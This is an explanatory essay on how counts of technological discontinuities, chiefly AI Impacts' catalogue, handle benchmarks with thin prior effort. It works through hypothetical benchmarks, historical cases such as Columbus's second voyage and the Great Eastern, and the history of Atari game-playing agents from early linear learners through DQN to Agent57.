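# Benchmarks with no serious prior effort and how counts of discontinuities treat them

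## What a jump is measured against, and why a missing baseline matters

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed task with a score, which researchers use to compare systems. On some benchmarks, teams compete every year and the best score rises gradually. Others have only a few scores, from students, hobbyists or the people who built the test, until a large laboratory posts a far higher one. People often cite these laboratory results when arguing about whether AI advances in sudden leaps. But calling a result a leap requires knowing how fast scores were rising before it, and nobody knows that when there are so few earlier scores.

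Four games come up often. Atari games are video games from an early home console, and researchers run them in an emulator so that a program can play them for points. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. Heads-up no-limit poker is two-player poker in which a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. Programs reached the level of skilled human players in all four during the 2010s, though the amount of earlier work varied from game to game.

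Most of those programs relied on reinforcement learning, in which the program, or "agent", tries actions, receives a reward such as points or a win, and adjusts itself to make the actions that led to reward more likely. In self-play, the agent plays against a copy of itself, often an earlier one, so it can practise for as long as its owners pay for computing time. A laboratory with a large budget can therefore buy far more practice in a few weeks than a hobbyist could ever afford.

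People count jumps for evidence on whether AI progress comes suddenly. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the likely course of AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collects abrupt advances in ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies, and uses their frequency as a starting estimate of how likely such jumps are in AI. The group thinks that if advanced AI arrives in a large jump, it is more likely to come sooner than predicted, to shift power and to be dangerous. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most mental work) adds that one party could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

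### Years ahead of trend

A benchmark's record series is the best published score at each date. The baseline for a new attempt is the record when the attempt began, and the prior trend is the rate at which the series was rising before the new result. Computer chess has an unusually good series, thanks to the ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association. In the ratings from 1984 to 2018, AI Impacts found a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years of earlier progress, and no jump worth more than ten years.

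To see what the calculation needs, suppose several groups have competed on Benchmark A since 2010. Nobody has worked on Benchmark B, though its makers once ran a simple program on it to check the scoring. In 2017 a professional team attempts both.

| Year | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 20 | no score |
| 2012 | 24 | no score |
| 2014 | 28 | no score |
| 2016 | 32 | 32 |
| 2017 (professional team) | 60 | 60 |

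The last two rows are the same in both columns, and a press release could describe the two results in the same words.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* turns a new record into years with a simple sum:

years ahead = (new record − last record) ÷ prior yearly rate − years since the last record

The rate is the average between the first and last points of whatever period the researcher takes to be the current trend. Benchmark A rose 12 points in six years, or 2 a year. At that pace the team's extra 28 points would have taken 14 years. Only one year passed, so the result is 13 years ahead of trend, which exceeds the ten-year threshold AI Impacts uses for a discontinuity. Without subtracting the elapsed time, a score of 60 in 2030 would also count as a discontinuity, even though it would be exactly on trend.

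Benchmark B has no known rate of progress to divide the jump by. Suppose someone finds an older score on it, from 2014. If that score was 31, the benchmark was gaining half a point a year and the team's result came 55 years early. If it was 4, the benchmark was gaining 14 points a year and the result came one year early. The team's work and the record it beat are the same in both cases.

Filling the gap with zeros, on the grounds that no program had scored anything on B before 2016, makes things worse. The prior rate of progress becomes zero, so the makers' throwaway program counts as infinitely many years ahead of trend. AI Impacts gets the same absurd result with the Xootr, a brand of scooter whose number presumably went from zero to one on the first day of production. It treats a metric's first step away from zero separately, as the beginning of progress, and reserves "discontinuity" for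 breaks in progress that had already begun.

An old score that nobody has challenged is more misleading. If the makers of B had posted their 32 in 2010, the record would have stood for seven years and the benchmark would have looked stuck. Seven flat years are some evidence that a task is hard if people tried to beat the record and failed, but in B's case nobody tried. A graph of the records looks the same either way, so one has to find out who was working on the problem.

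Even the 13-year figure for A depends on a judgement about the shape of the trend. AI Impacts tends to treat a series as linear unless it curves upward, and A's does not. But steady growth of about 8 percent a year also fits all four early scores to within a point, and it would put the result only about seven years ahead. Four scores over six years are too few to tell a line from a gentle exponential. For this reason Grace (2020), one of the main contributors to the AI Impacts catalogue, distinguishes jumps measured against unclear trends from "robust" jumps, which she judges to be clearly outside any plausible extrapolation.

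### Effort and the first serious attempt

Benchmark B lacked effort, meaning the people, money and compute (computing power) that anyone spends on improving that particular metric. A laboratory may spend billions on AI without spending anything on Benchmark B. The first serious attempt on a benchmark is the first project to aim a dedicated professional team and large resources at its score.

Outsiders can check much of how serious an earlier effort was. Author lists give a rough team size, and months of full-time work give a better measure where a project discloses them. Compute can be measured in processor-hours or, for a game, in years of simulated play during training. It is harder to quantify how directly the work aimed at the metric, and a project can use a lot of compute while treating the benchmark as a side concern. A university group may use a game only to show that a general learning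 method works, then stop with a record it could have doubled, while a hobbyist may spend ten years of evenings working only on the score.

"No prior effort" is almost never true, because somebody has usually run something on the benchmark. Suppose a laboratory puts 20 engineers on a benchmark for two years. If the earlier record came from two students who worked on it for a summer, about half a person-year, the laboratory used 80 times as much labour. If it came from academic groups that put in 15 person-years between them, the ratio is under three. A journalist could describe either benchmark as neglected, but only the academics' scores are much use for estimating what a determined team could have reached that year.

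The breadth of a metric also affects how abruptly it moves. AI Impacts expects miles per dollar to change more abruptly for Xootr scooters than for scooters generally, and more abruptly for scooters than for all transport. Similarly, one video game may have no record history even though game-playing programs have a long one, and a team that starts work on that game brings methods that other people developed on other games.

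AI Impacts sets aside jumps in metrics that nobody is trying to do well on. Its example is the number of eight-foot unicorns made of marshmallow, which might shoot up if one rich person took an interest. The group's reasons are that the underlying technology would not have changed, and that the number would not have jumped if anybody had cared about it. The first reason applies poorly to games. Making marshmallow unicorns takes only money, but a program that beats professionals at a strategy game may need a new method, which is no less new because few people were working on the benchmark. The second reason is a prediction about how effort affects progress, and it needs its own evidence.

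AI Impacts is more cautious about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Some people had told the group that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in the ability to play several games with one system. AI Impacts replies that even if it was, someone would have to check whether anybody had put effort into that metric, which the group had not done. It would think further jumps around AGI more likely if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity on a metric that had received some prior effort. On this view, even a large jump on a neglected benchmark is weaker evidence about AI.

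### Three verdicts and their tests

A large result on a benchmark is a discontinuity if it departs from an established trend. The test depends only on what came before the result. There must be at least two earlier records (the minimum that AI Impacts works with), both dated and scored under the same rules, and no strong reason to think that better scores went unrecorded. The result must be more than ten years ahead of the trend, and the trend must be clear enough that the reasonable ways of drawing it agree. The hypothetical result on Benchmark A is more than ten years ahead of a linear trend but not of an exponential one, so it is a discontinuity by the standard calculation, but a weak one.

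A result is the start of a trend if it has no usable history but later records carry on from the new level. One later record is weak evidence of a trend. When a series seems to have entered a faster phase, AI Impacts generally waits for the third point before it treats the faster rate as the trend, and a similar standard is sensible here, with the result itself and two later records as the three points. Suppose that B goes on to records of 66, 71 and 77 in 2018, 2019 and 2020. The 60 then starts a series that gains almost 6 points a year, and that rate is the baseline for judging a surprise in 2021. Running the rate backwards to conclude that the 60 came about four years early would mistake a difference in effort for a difference in time, because the rate after 2017 is what professional teams achieve, and none were working on the benchmark in 2016.

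Neither verdict applies when there is no usable history before the result and no continuing series after it. A series may stop because the score reaches its maximum, the team moves on to another project, or no rival has the resources to follow. The result still shows that a team with those resources could do the task by that date, which may be earlier than most people expected, but it doesn't show how fast progress was before or after it.

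These verdicts can change. If new teams take up a benchmark that looks abandoned, their records would make a result classed as "neither" the start of a trend. If someone finds an old tournament table that supplies the missing history, the result could prove to be a discontinuity or ordinary progress.

Benchmarks without a usable history can greatly change the measured rate of discontinuities, depending on how they are counted. Suppose six of ten benchmarks have usable histories, and one of those six saw a jump of more than ten years. On the other four, a first serious attempt set a record far above an amateur's score. Leaving those four out gives a rate of one in six, while counting them all as jumps gives five in ten. Counting them as benchmarks without jumps gives one in ten, but this treats missing data as evidence of smooth progress.

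## A historical catalogue of discontinuities and its rule for short histories

AI Impacts repeatedly ran into the problem of Benchmark B when it counted jumps in past technologies. Its cases are mostly ships, buildings, guns and telegraph cables, and for some the history before the famous jump consists of two or three doubtful numbers. Each time, the group had to decide whether to leave the case out, count it as a jump or count it as ordinary progress, and those decisions are the closest thing to a precedent for the games.

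### From ninety suggestions to a figure in years

AI Impacts researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Some came from people who answered a Facebook question or a bounty on the group's website, and the researchers found others by searching for images of abrupt graphs. They then looked for metrics for each technology. For the cotton gin, a machine that pulls the seeds out of cotton, they list the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth, the number of workers injured and the value of cotton. The choice of metric matters because an invention can cause a jump in one and little change in another. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per unit of weight, but the group found no clear progress in their cost-effectiveness as explosives.

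The researchers didn't pursue many suggestions because they couldn't find data, and about fifty remain unexamined or unfinished. They also left out metrics that interest nobody, such as those about marshmallow unicorns, so an obscure benchmark could be excluded before anyone looks at its history. The well-known games probably wouldn't be, since the researchers favoured cases where somebody already suspected a jump.

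The researchers then converted each new record into years ahead of trend, using the calculation given earlier. In their example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had averaged two units a year. A new development then reaches 800 units. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so subtracting the five years since the last record gives a discontinuity of 95 years.

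The group calls a jump of ten to a hundred years "moderate" and a longer one "large", so the 95-year example is moderate. A researcher then judges, without a numerical test, whether the jump is also robust. Even a jump of a thousand years may not count as robust if the earlier points are few or don't fit a consistent curve.

### How a first attempt drops out

The rule requiring at least two earlier records excludes Benchmark B, because its makers posted only one score. The professional team's 60 would be the second point in the series. The researchers would use it to help set the trend for later records, but they wouldn't measure it as a possible discontinuity.

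AI Impacts also excludes a point with two predecessors if it suspects that earlier records are missing. Two improvements to the cotton gin, in 1747 and 1788, each look more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but the researchers leave them out because they think their ignorance of early gins could easily account for both. Similarly, they did not measure discontinuities in Atlantic crossings between 1493 and 1841. Their only records for that period came from a database of more than 36,000 slave voyages, in which three trips were so much faster than the rest that the researchers suspected errors or unusual ships. They still used those trips to help estimate the long-run trend.

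The third-point rule for faster growth affects the records that come after a first attempt. Aeroplanes took the Atlantic speed record in 1919, at 106 knots against 26 for the fastest liner. The next record was about 138 knots, in 1937, and an airliner, the Focke-Wulf Condor, reached 174 the year after. To judge the Condor, the third aeroplane on the list, the researchers dropped the liners and used the pace between the first two flights, which put the Condor 19 years ahead. They then decided that the new trend had too few points to be clear, so the Condor doesn't count as a robust discontinuity either. If a laboratory's first result on a game led to a quick run of further records, the same procedure would soon compare each new record with the laboratories' own pace, and most would look ordinary.

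### Columbus's second voyage

One case in the catalogue looks a lot like a neglected benchmark. The series for Atlantic crossing speed starts with an estimate of about 2.7 knots for the year 999, followed by 3.3 knots for Columbus's first voyage in 1492. In 1493 his second voyage averaged 5.8 knots. Speed had risen about 21 percent in the previous 494 years, and at that rate the second voyage's further increase of 77 percent would have taken nearly 1,500 years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* gives the discontinuity as 1,465 years, more than four times the size of the one from the first non-stop flight.

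AI Impacts explains the jump of fourteen centuries in a year without assuming that sailing improved by that much. Crossing times vary a lot by chance, the crew had learned from the first trip, and the second voyage was heading for its destination on purpose. With a longer history of crossings, the first voyage wouldn't have been a record. In its summary spreadsheet, AI Impacts answers "no" to whether this was a clear and impressive jump, giving the reasons "trend too short" and "nobody trying".

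The baseline for Columbus's voyage came from someone who wasn't trying to do well on the metric, just as a game's makers might run a simple program once to check that the scoring works. But the voyage had two predecessors, the minimum required, so it stayed in the catalogue as a large discontinuity. It appears three times because the group kept separate Atlantic trends for passengers, short messages and military payloads, and in 1493 one ship could have carried all of them. These entries make up three of the catalogue's 88 discontinuities and three of its 39 large ones, but none of its 20 robust ones. Citing the 88 as evidence that technology often leaps therefore means counting one voyage by a practised crew three times.

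The Paris Gun shows that a jump can count as a discontinuity even when little effort preceded it. This German weapon of 1918, built to shell Paris from 75 miles away, sent its shells about 25 miles up, which the group counts as a robust discontinuity of 227 years in the altitude of man-made objects. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth building, and that altitude was a by-product of other aims. If so, nobody had been trying very hard for altitude either, but unlike in the Columbus case, there was a fairly steady earlier trend to jump from.

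A short trend does not always disqualify an event. The Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, is one of the catalogue's ten large robust events, although the researchers describe its history as "old, sparse". The tallest known structures had grown from 5 to 13 metres over several thousand years, and Djoser stands 62.5 metres high. A fivefold jump after such slow growth is harder to dismiss than a 77 percent one, so both verdicts are defensible. Still, Djoser would look much less abrupt if an older building of 40 metres turned up, and a record is surely more likely to be missing for 4000 BC than for the 2010s.

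### A ship without a history of its own

The *Great Eastern*, a British passenger ship launched in 1858, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. The researchers had no long data series for the world's largest ships, so they used one for the Royal Navy's biggest warships, which went back to 1637.

Because warships are ships, the world record for ship size could never have been lower than the navy's. In 1855 the largest ship in the world, the liner *Persia*, was only about 4 percent bigger than the largest warship, so the world record can't have been growing much faster than the navy's. Naval tonnage had grown about 0.43 percent a year, and at that rate a sixfold increase takes about 420 years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* reports a discontinuity of 416 years by tonnage and 407 by displacement, which is the ship's weight.

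One could try the same argument on a game. Suppose hobbyists had held a yearly contest for programs, and shortly before a laboratory began working on the game, the best program anywhere was only slightly better than the contest's winner. The overall record can't have risen much faster than the contest's, so the contest results could stand in for the missing history. This requires several years of comparable contest scores and a test of the best outside program against the winner, and a game whose makers ran a single test has neither.

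The 400-year figure for the *Great Eastern* also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to past ships. Naval tonnage fits a hyperbola better than it fits steady growth, and that hyperbola goes to infinity in about 1869. Measured against it, the ship was 11 years early by tonnage, which is about the most that any ship of its date could have been, since the curve reaches infinity 11 years later. The group still classes the jump as robust, because it expects technological trends to be linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else.

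The *Great Eastern* lost money and didn't start a trend. No ship exceeded its length until 1899 or its gross tonnage until 1901. A later post on the group's blog, *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, says that many of the ship and building records happened mainly because someone had the means and the desire to set them with materials and methods that were already available. That could also describe some first serious attempts on benchmarks. The *Great Eastern* still counts as a discontinuity, because the test depends only on what came before.

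### Entry thresholds

Two of the largest Atlantic jumps have an entry threshold, a minimum that a new kind of system must reach before it can appear in a record series.

The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the ocean liner that held the record in 1909. Grace points out that if it had also been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the shortest crossing is some 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes became much faster over the next 16 years, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record because none of them could get across. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in around 16 hours, at four times the liners' speed. The record then reflected 16 years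 of improvement at once, which produced a discontinuity of 351 years.

The intercontinental ballistic missile had a stricter threshold, because it flies without power for most of its journey and its range therefore depends on its speed. The Soviet R-7 of 1957 travelled at roughly 10,000 knots, against 288 for the fastest aeroplane in the series, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the jump at about 500 years. AI Impacts wasn't sure of the R-7's speed, so it calculated that the jump would fall below a hundred years only if the missile's horizontal speed were under 2,314 knots. A missile that slow would come down within 300 kilometres, so any missile that could cross an ocean in 1957 would have been a large discontinuity.

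A threshold produces a jump only if the new technology is improving faster than the old one. If rockets had improved no faster than aeroplanes, aeroplanes would have been nearly as fast by the time a rocket could cross, and the record would have risen smoothly. The faster improvement also makes the jump predictable. Grace thinks somebody watching rocket speeds could have forecast it.

A laboratory's first entry on a game resembles the 1919 flight in that the team's methods may have been improving for years on other tasks. To judge how surprising the result was, one would look at how those methods had performed elsewhere, as one might have looked at aeroplane speeds over land in 1918.

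But a game usually has no minimum like the 1,600 miles an aeroplane must fly to get a crossing time. A program that has barely learned the rules still gets a score, though the score won't appear in a list of best scores if a hand-written program does better. A program that improved gradually, with a published score at each stage, would overtake the old record by a small margin. If a program beats the record by a large margin, its team must have either skipped the intermediate stages or not published them. When a team goes from nothing to a champion-level program in two years, the program passes through those stages during training, and the team publishes only the final result.

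There could be a real threshold if a method failed completely below some amount of training and worked above it. Smaller runs that failed would be evidence of this, and a project can report them. Without that evidence, the barrier may have been only that nobody had paid for the attempt. That would explain why the old record was low, but unlike a missile's minimum speed, it isn't a property of the technology.

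Even a real threshold wouldn't settle how to count such a result. The 1919 flight counts as a robust discontinuity because liners had set records frequently since 1841, often as their companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title. If no ship had ever crossed, Alcock and Brown would have set the first record, and the method would have had no earlier records to compare it with.

### What the catalogue contains

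| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Robust | Robust and over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Distinct events | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

One event can cause discontinuities in several trends, so 63 events account for 88 discontinuities. The ten large robust events are the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun, the 1919 flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Five more events were robust but smaller, among them the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa. The other 48, including Columbus, departed from trends too unclear to make the departure remarkable. Grace gives the number of trends as 37 near the beginning of her summary and 38 at the end, and the project's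 main page has 38. The difference is trivial, but she expects further work to produce many small changes because so many of the entries involve judgement.

The proportions are weak evidence about technology in general. Twelve of 38 trends, about a third, had a large robust discontinuity, but the researchers went looking for trends that might have one. AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound. It also warns that rates per year depend heavily on how many thousands of years of poor data are included at the start of a series. A commenter on the blog post about patterns objected that drawing lessons from these cases neglects technologies that developed smoothly, such as computers and mobile phones, and the post's author replied that the objection was basically right.

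Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest known superconducting temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before a material discovered in 1987 brought a jump of 140 years' progress, and afterwards the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and there are exceptions in both directions. Growth in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, but the group found no discontinuity when it measured against the whole series. The Egyptian pyramids produced five jumps in the height record in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

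If the pattern holds, later progress won't help much to tell a discontinuity from the start of a trend, because a faster pace often follows both. That judgment has to rest on the history before the result, which a neglected benchmark lacks. The pattern does give some reason to expect more records soon after a first serious attempt, provided someone keeps working on the benchmark.

### Effort and the two AI trends

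The catalogue has some indirect evidence on whether effort makes progress smoother. During the Blue Riband period, when shipping companies were competing for Atlantic speed, the only discontinuity was a ten-year one from the steamship *Oregon* in 1884. There were several larger ones in the age of flight, when people seem to have cared less about the record. In 1979 an aircraft from 1965 set the record for a subsonic airliner in what sounds like an unplanned attempt, so it could probably have done so much earlier. AI Impacts reads this as weak support for the idea that neglected metrics jump more. The support does seem weak, since attention to the record changed at the same time as aeroplanes replaced ships.

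The researchers distinguished "features", which are desirable but aren't the main purpose of the work, from "performance proxies", which come close to it. The size of a ship is a feature, and the amount of cotton a worker can gin in a day is a performance proxy. Among metrics for products, the 16 feature trends had 73 discontinuities in total and the six performance trends had two. People presumably work harder on the main purpose of a thing than on its incidental features, which would partly explain the difference. However, the feature trends include all the series for ships and tall structures, which overlap heavily and in some cases cover thousands of years with sparse data.

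Grace lists as a question for later work whether trends have fewer discontinuities when more effort goes directly into maximising the metric. The project's spreadsheet has columns for a spike in effort and for the effort directed at each metric, but the researchers left most of the cells blank, so the spreadsheet can't be used to answer this question.

Only two of the trends concern AI, and neither had a substantial discontinuity. The first is ImageNet, a yearly competition in which programs label photographs. Every team mislabelled at least 25 percent of the images in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, mislabelled 16.4 percent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concludes that this was less than ten years ahead of trend, but that trend is based on only two years of results, the minimum the method allows. If the result had been 15 years,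 a researcher would have had good reason to mark it as not robust, and the finding of no substantial discontinuity deserves the same caution. AlexNet is sometimes offered as the obvious leap in modern AI, and the catalogue doesn't confirm that or give much reason to reject it.

The other trend is in chess, where the long record of ratings supports a much firmer conclusion. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* identifies a notable four-year discontinuity in 2008 in otherwise regular progress. This is apparently the jump of about five years' progress described earlier, minus the year it took.

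Chess programmers had been improving their programs for decades, and ImageNet teams had been entering a contest every year, before the results in question. The catalogue has no AI benchmark on which a large laboratory made the first serious attempt. It also omits Go, although *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, a separate study by Nuño Sempere, quotes an AI Impacts list of research projects that includes Go programs as a particularly important case to check.

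## Atari games: a new test, thin baselines and a series that continued

Atari was the earliest of the four games that people cite as leaps. Its early history is easy to check because the researchers who built the test also published the first scores on it, and DeepMind listed those scores in the same table as its own.

### The first agents

The Atari 2600 console went on sale in 1977 with 128 bytes of memory, and developers wrote more than 900 games for it. Its joystick allows only 18 actions. A modern computer can run the games at up to 2,000 frames a second, more than 30 times their normal speed, so a student can give a program a lot of practice for very little money.

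*Game-Independent AI Agents for Playing Atari 2600 Console Games* (Naddaf, 2010), a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, describes the first version of the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program read an Atari game's screen and score and press its buttons. As far as Naddaf knew, researchers had designed every earlier video-game learner for a single game. One from 2008 could get past the first screen of *Pitfall!*. Naddaf wanted agents with no built-in knowledge of any particular game. He tuned his on four games and tested them on 50 others, which he picked at random after the tuning.

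His learning agents estimate how many points each joystick action will lead to. The programmer lists many yes-or-no features, such as whether a certain colour appears in a certain block of the screen. The agent gives each feature a weight, and its estimate for an action is the sum of the weights of the features present. After each move it compares the estimate with what happened and adjusts the weights. Researchers call such an agent linear. It can't learn that a ball on the left is good only when the paddle is on the left too, unless somebody has listed that combination as a feature.

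The agent that read colours off the screen beat random play on 72 percent of the test games, and on 56 percent it beat a program that repeats one well-chosen action for the whole game. Naddaf also tried search agents, which don't learn. They save the emulator's state, try many sequences of moves, then restore that state and play the most promising sequence. The search agents generally did better than the learners, and on four test games they beat Naddaf's own scores, but they ran at about two frames a second.

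His scores can't extend the later record back to 2010. He stopped every game after 1,800 frames, or 30 seconds, and his 54 games did not include Breakout, which later became the standard example.

A research notebook from the University of Texas, *Atari Video Game Learning* (2011), records a project's switch to Atari in June 2011 and mentions a difficulty that Naddaf had described. In July 2012 Bellemare, Naddaf and two colleagues released the first version of *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2013), which made Atari a shared benchmark. The paper proposed 55 games, reported scores for linear learners and for search, and used a beginner for the human comparison. Three of the four also published an improved linear agent in 2012, with features that pick out the parts of the screen the player controls. The author lists suggest that all this work took a few person-years, spread over dozens of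 games.

### How the deep Q-network works

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the hand-made features with a neural network that works from the pixels. The seven authors, all at DeepMind, then an independent London company, called their program a deep Q-network, or DQN. A Q-value is the expected number of points from taking a given action now and playing as well as possible afterwards, with later points counting slightly less than earlier ones.

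The program turns each screen grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels. It gives the network the last four frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Two layers of filters pick out patterns, a layer of 256 units combines them, and the output layer produces one Q-value for each joystick action. The program usually takes the action with the highest value, but it also makes random moves to learn about actions it would otherwise not try. All its moves are random at the start, and one in ten is random after a million frames.

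To learn, the program compares the Q-value of the action it took with a target:

target = points just earned + γ × (highest Q-value on the next screen)

Here γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later points. Suppose the network gives "left" a value of 5.0, the move earns one point, and the best action on the next screen has a value of 4.5. With γ at 0.99 the target is about 5.46, so the training step raises the value of "left" slightly. Over many such steps, the network also learns to give higher values to the earlier moves that led to points.

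Researchers had known since the 1990s that this can go badly wrong with a neural network. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from that period, reached a superhuman level using a network and self-play, but the same approach did less well at chess, Go and checkers. Most of the field then preferred linear methods, whose behaviour was easier to guarantee. So the Atari baselines were weak partly because few people had worked on them, and partly because those people used the kind of method that theory recommended.

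Training is difficult partly because successive screens are nearly identical, so the network learns from almost the same example many times in a row. The program's choices also determine what it sees next. If it starts to favour the left, most of its new examples come from the left. DQN addresses both problems with experience replay. It stores its experience from the most recent million frames and trains on batches of 32 drawn at random. The technique dates from a 1993 report on robot learning. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, switching it off made DQN's results much worse.

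The target is another source of instability because it contains the network's own Q-values, so it changes whenever the network does. The version DeepMind published in 2015 takes those Q-values from a target network, a separate copy that is updated only at intervals. The target for a given transition therefore stays fixed between updates.

DeepMind's team trained DQN for 10 million frames per game. If that counts only the frames on which the program chose an action, usually every fourth, it comes to about 40 million frames of play. Naddaf had given his learners 18 million. DQN therefore had only modestly more practice, and most of the gain must have come from the network and the replay method. The image-processing code came from AlexNet, the 2012 photograph-labelling network, so DQN applied to Atari a method that was already improving quickly on another benchmark. Mnih and colleagues cropped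 the screen to a square only because that code required square images.

### Scores in 2013 and 2015

Researchers usually report Atari results as human-normalised scores, which put random play at 0 percent and a human tester at 100:

normalised score = (program − random) ÷ (human − random)

The table applies this to the averages that Mnih and colleagues published in 2013. The "earlier learner" means whichever of the two linear agents from Alberta scored higher.

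| Game | Earlier learner | DQN | Human | Earlier learner, normalised | DQN, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 20% | 53% |
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 | 16% | 560% |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 | 43% | 128% |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 | 20% | 232% |
| Q\*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 4% | 10% |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 2% | 6% |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 3% | 11% |

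DQN multiplied the old score by 28 on Breakout, but by only two or three on five of the other games. The median normalised score rose from 16 to 53 percent. DQN stayed far below the human tester on the last three games because, its designers said, those games need strategies that extend over long periods.

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) extended the method to 49 games and reported performance comparable to that of a professional games tester. It has 19 authors, up from seven on the 2013 paper. Two of them, Joel Veness and Marc Bellemare, had also co-written the Arcade Learning Environment paper, which supplied the earlier baselines.

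### Breakout in years

In Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks. Random play scores 1.2, the first linear agent 5.2, the improved linear agent 6 and DQN 168. DQN beat the record for learning programs by 162 points.

AI Impacts' rule requires a yearly rate of progress, and the two earlier scores are 0.8 points apart. Both came from the same group in 2012. The second agent added features to the first, so it presumably came later, but the papers don't establish how much later. If the gap was a full year, DQN's 162-point jump equals about 200 years of progress (162 ÷ 0.8), and a shorter gap reduces that figure proportionally. If the gap was one month, DQN was 16 years ahead of trend, after subtracting the year since the last record. If it was under three weeks, DQN was less than ten years ahead and would not count as a discontinuity. By journal dates, the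 score of 5.2 came out in 2013, after the 6, and was never a record.

Other ways of filling in the history give other answers:

| Earlier points | Shape of trend | DQN's years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2, then 6 a year later | straight line | about 200 |
| 5.2, then 6 a year later | steady percentage growth | 22 |
| Random play in 2010, then 6 in 2012 | straight line | about 66 |
| Random play in 2010, then 6 in 2012 | steady percentage growth | 3 |
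| 6 in 2012, then 52 in 2013 | straight line | under 4 |

The 52 in the last row comes from HyperNEAT, a method that evolves a separate neural network for each game. It is HyperNEAT's best single game, so the row compares it with DQN's best game, 225, but the row's 2012 figure is an average. HyperNEAT also relied on finding one fixed sequence of moves that worked, and a small random disturbance could make that sequence fail. This comparison is poor, but someone who graphed "best published score" without reading the methods could easily make it.

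The choice of metric also affects whether DQN's Breakout score counts as a jump. The Arcade Learning Environment paper reports 364.4 for a search agent, more than twice DQN's average, so DQN didn't set a record among all programs that play the game. Its score is a jump only if search agents are counted separately. Most researchers would do that, which is reasonable because the search agent could try out moves in a copy of the game, while DQN had only the screen.

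Breakout would probably be excluded under AI Impacts' rules, because two scores from the same group in the same year don't establish a rate. A researcher who accepted some guess at the gap would have to treat DQN like Columbus's second voyage, as a possibly enormous jump that isn't robust. But the "nobody trying" verdict on that voyage would be unfair to the Alberta group, which did want high scores, although on 55 games at once.

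### From DQN to Agent57

Many groups then worked on improving DQN. One change makes the program replay most often the moves whose results it predicted worst. Another makes it predict the whole spread of possible future scores instead of the average. Rainbow, published in 2017, combined six such improvements and reached a median normalised score of about 200 percent.

Later systems ran many copies of a game at once and trained one network on the experience from all of them. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) compared DeepMind's most recent systems of this kind on the 57 games that had become the standard set. The capped mean in the table counts every score above 100 percent as 100, so a huge score on one game can't make up for a failure on another.

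| System | Year | Games above human, of 57 | Median | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2018 | 52 | 1,936% | 94% |
| MuZero | 2019 | 51 | 2,382% | 90% |
| Never Give Up | 2020 | 51 | 1,360% | 95% |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 57 | 1,933% | 100% |

MuZero, which learns a model of the game and plans with it, has the best median but the worst capped mean. It scored about 27,000 percent on Beam Rider and no better than random play on Venture. The games these systems still failed at were mostly of two kinds. In some, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first reward. In others, such as Skiing, the program receives the penalties for missed gates only at the end of the run, all at once.

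Agent57 builds on Never Give Up, which extends R2D2 with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. It trains 32 styles of play, which range from highly exploratory to purely score-seeking and weight distant rewards differently. A controller tries out the styles and increases its use of those that are earning points. The network also estimates the bonus and the real score separately, so that one doesn't swamp the other. With these changes, Agent57 became the first such agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games.

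The step from 52 games to 57 was less sudden than it could look, because the same paper reports a result in between. Adding only the controller to a variant of R2D2 took it from 52 games to 54. Agent57 also made its progress over a long training run. It passed the human baseline on 51 games in the first 5 billion frames, but on Skiing only after 78 billion.

Those budgets make it hard to read the series as a trend over time. Researchers usually trained Rainbow for 200 million frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 scored about 3,100 on the game Alien after 1 billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion. A laboratory could have produced a large jump on that game without any new idea, just by training the program for longer.

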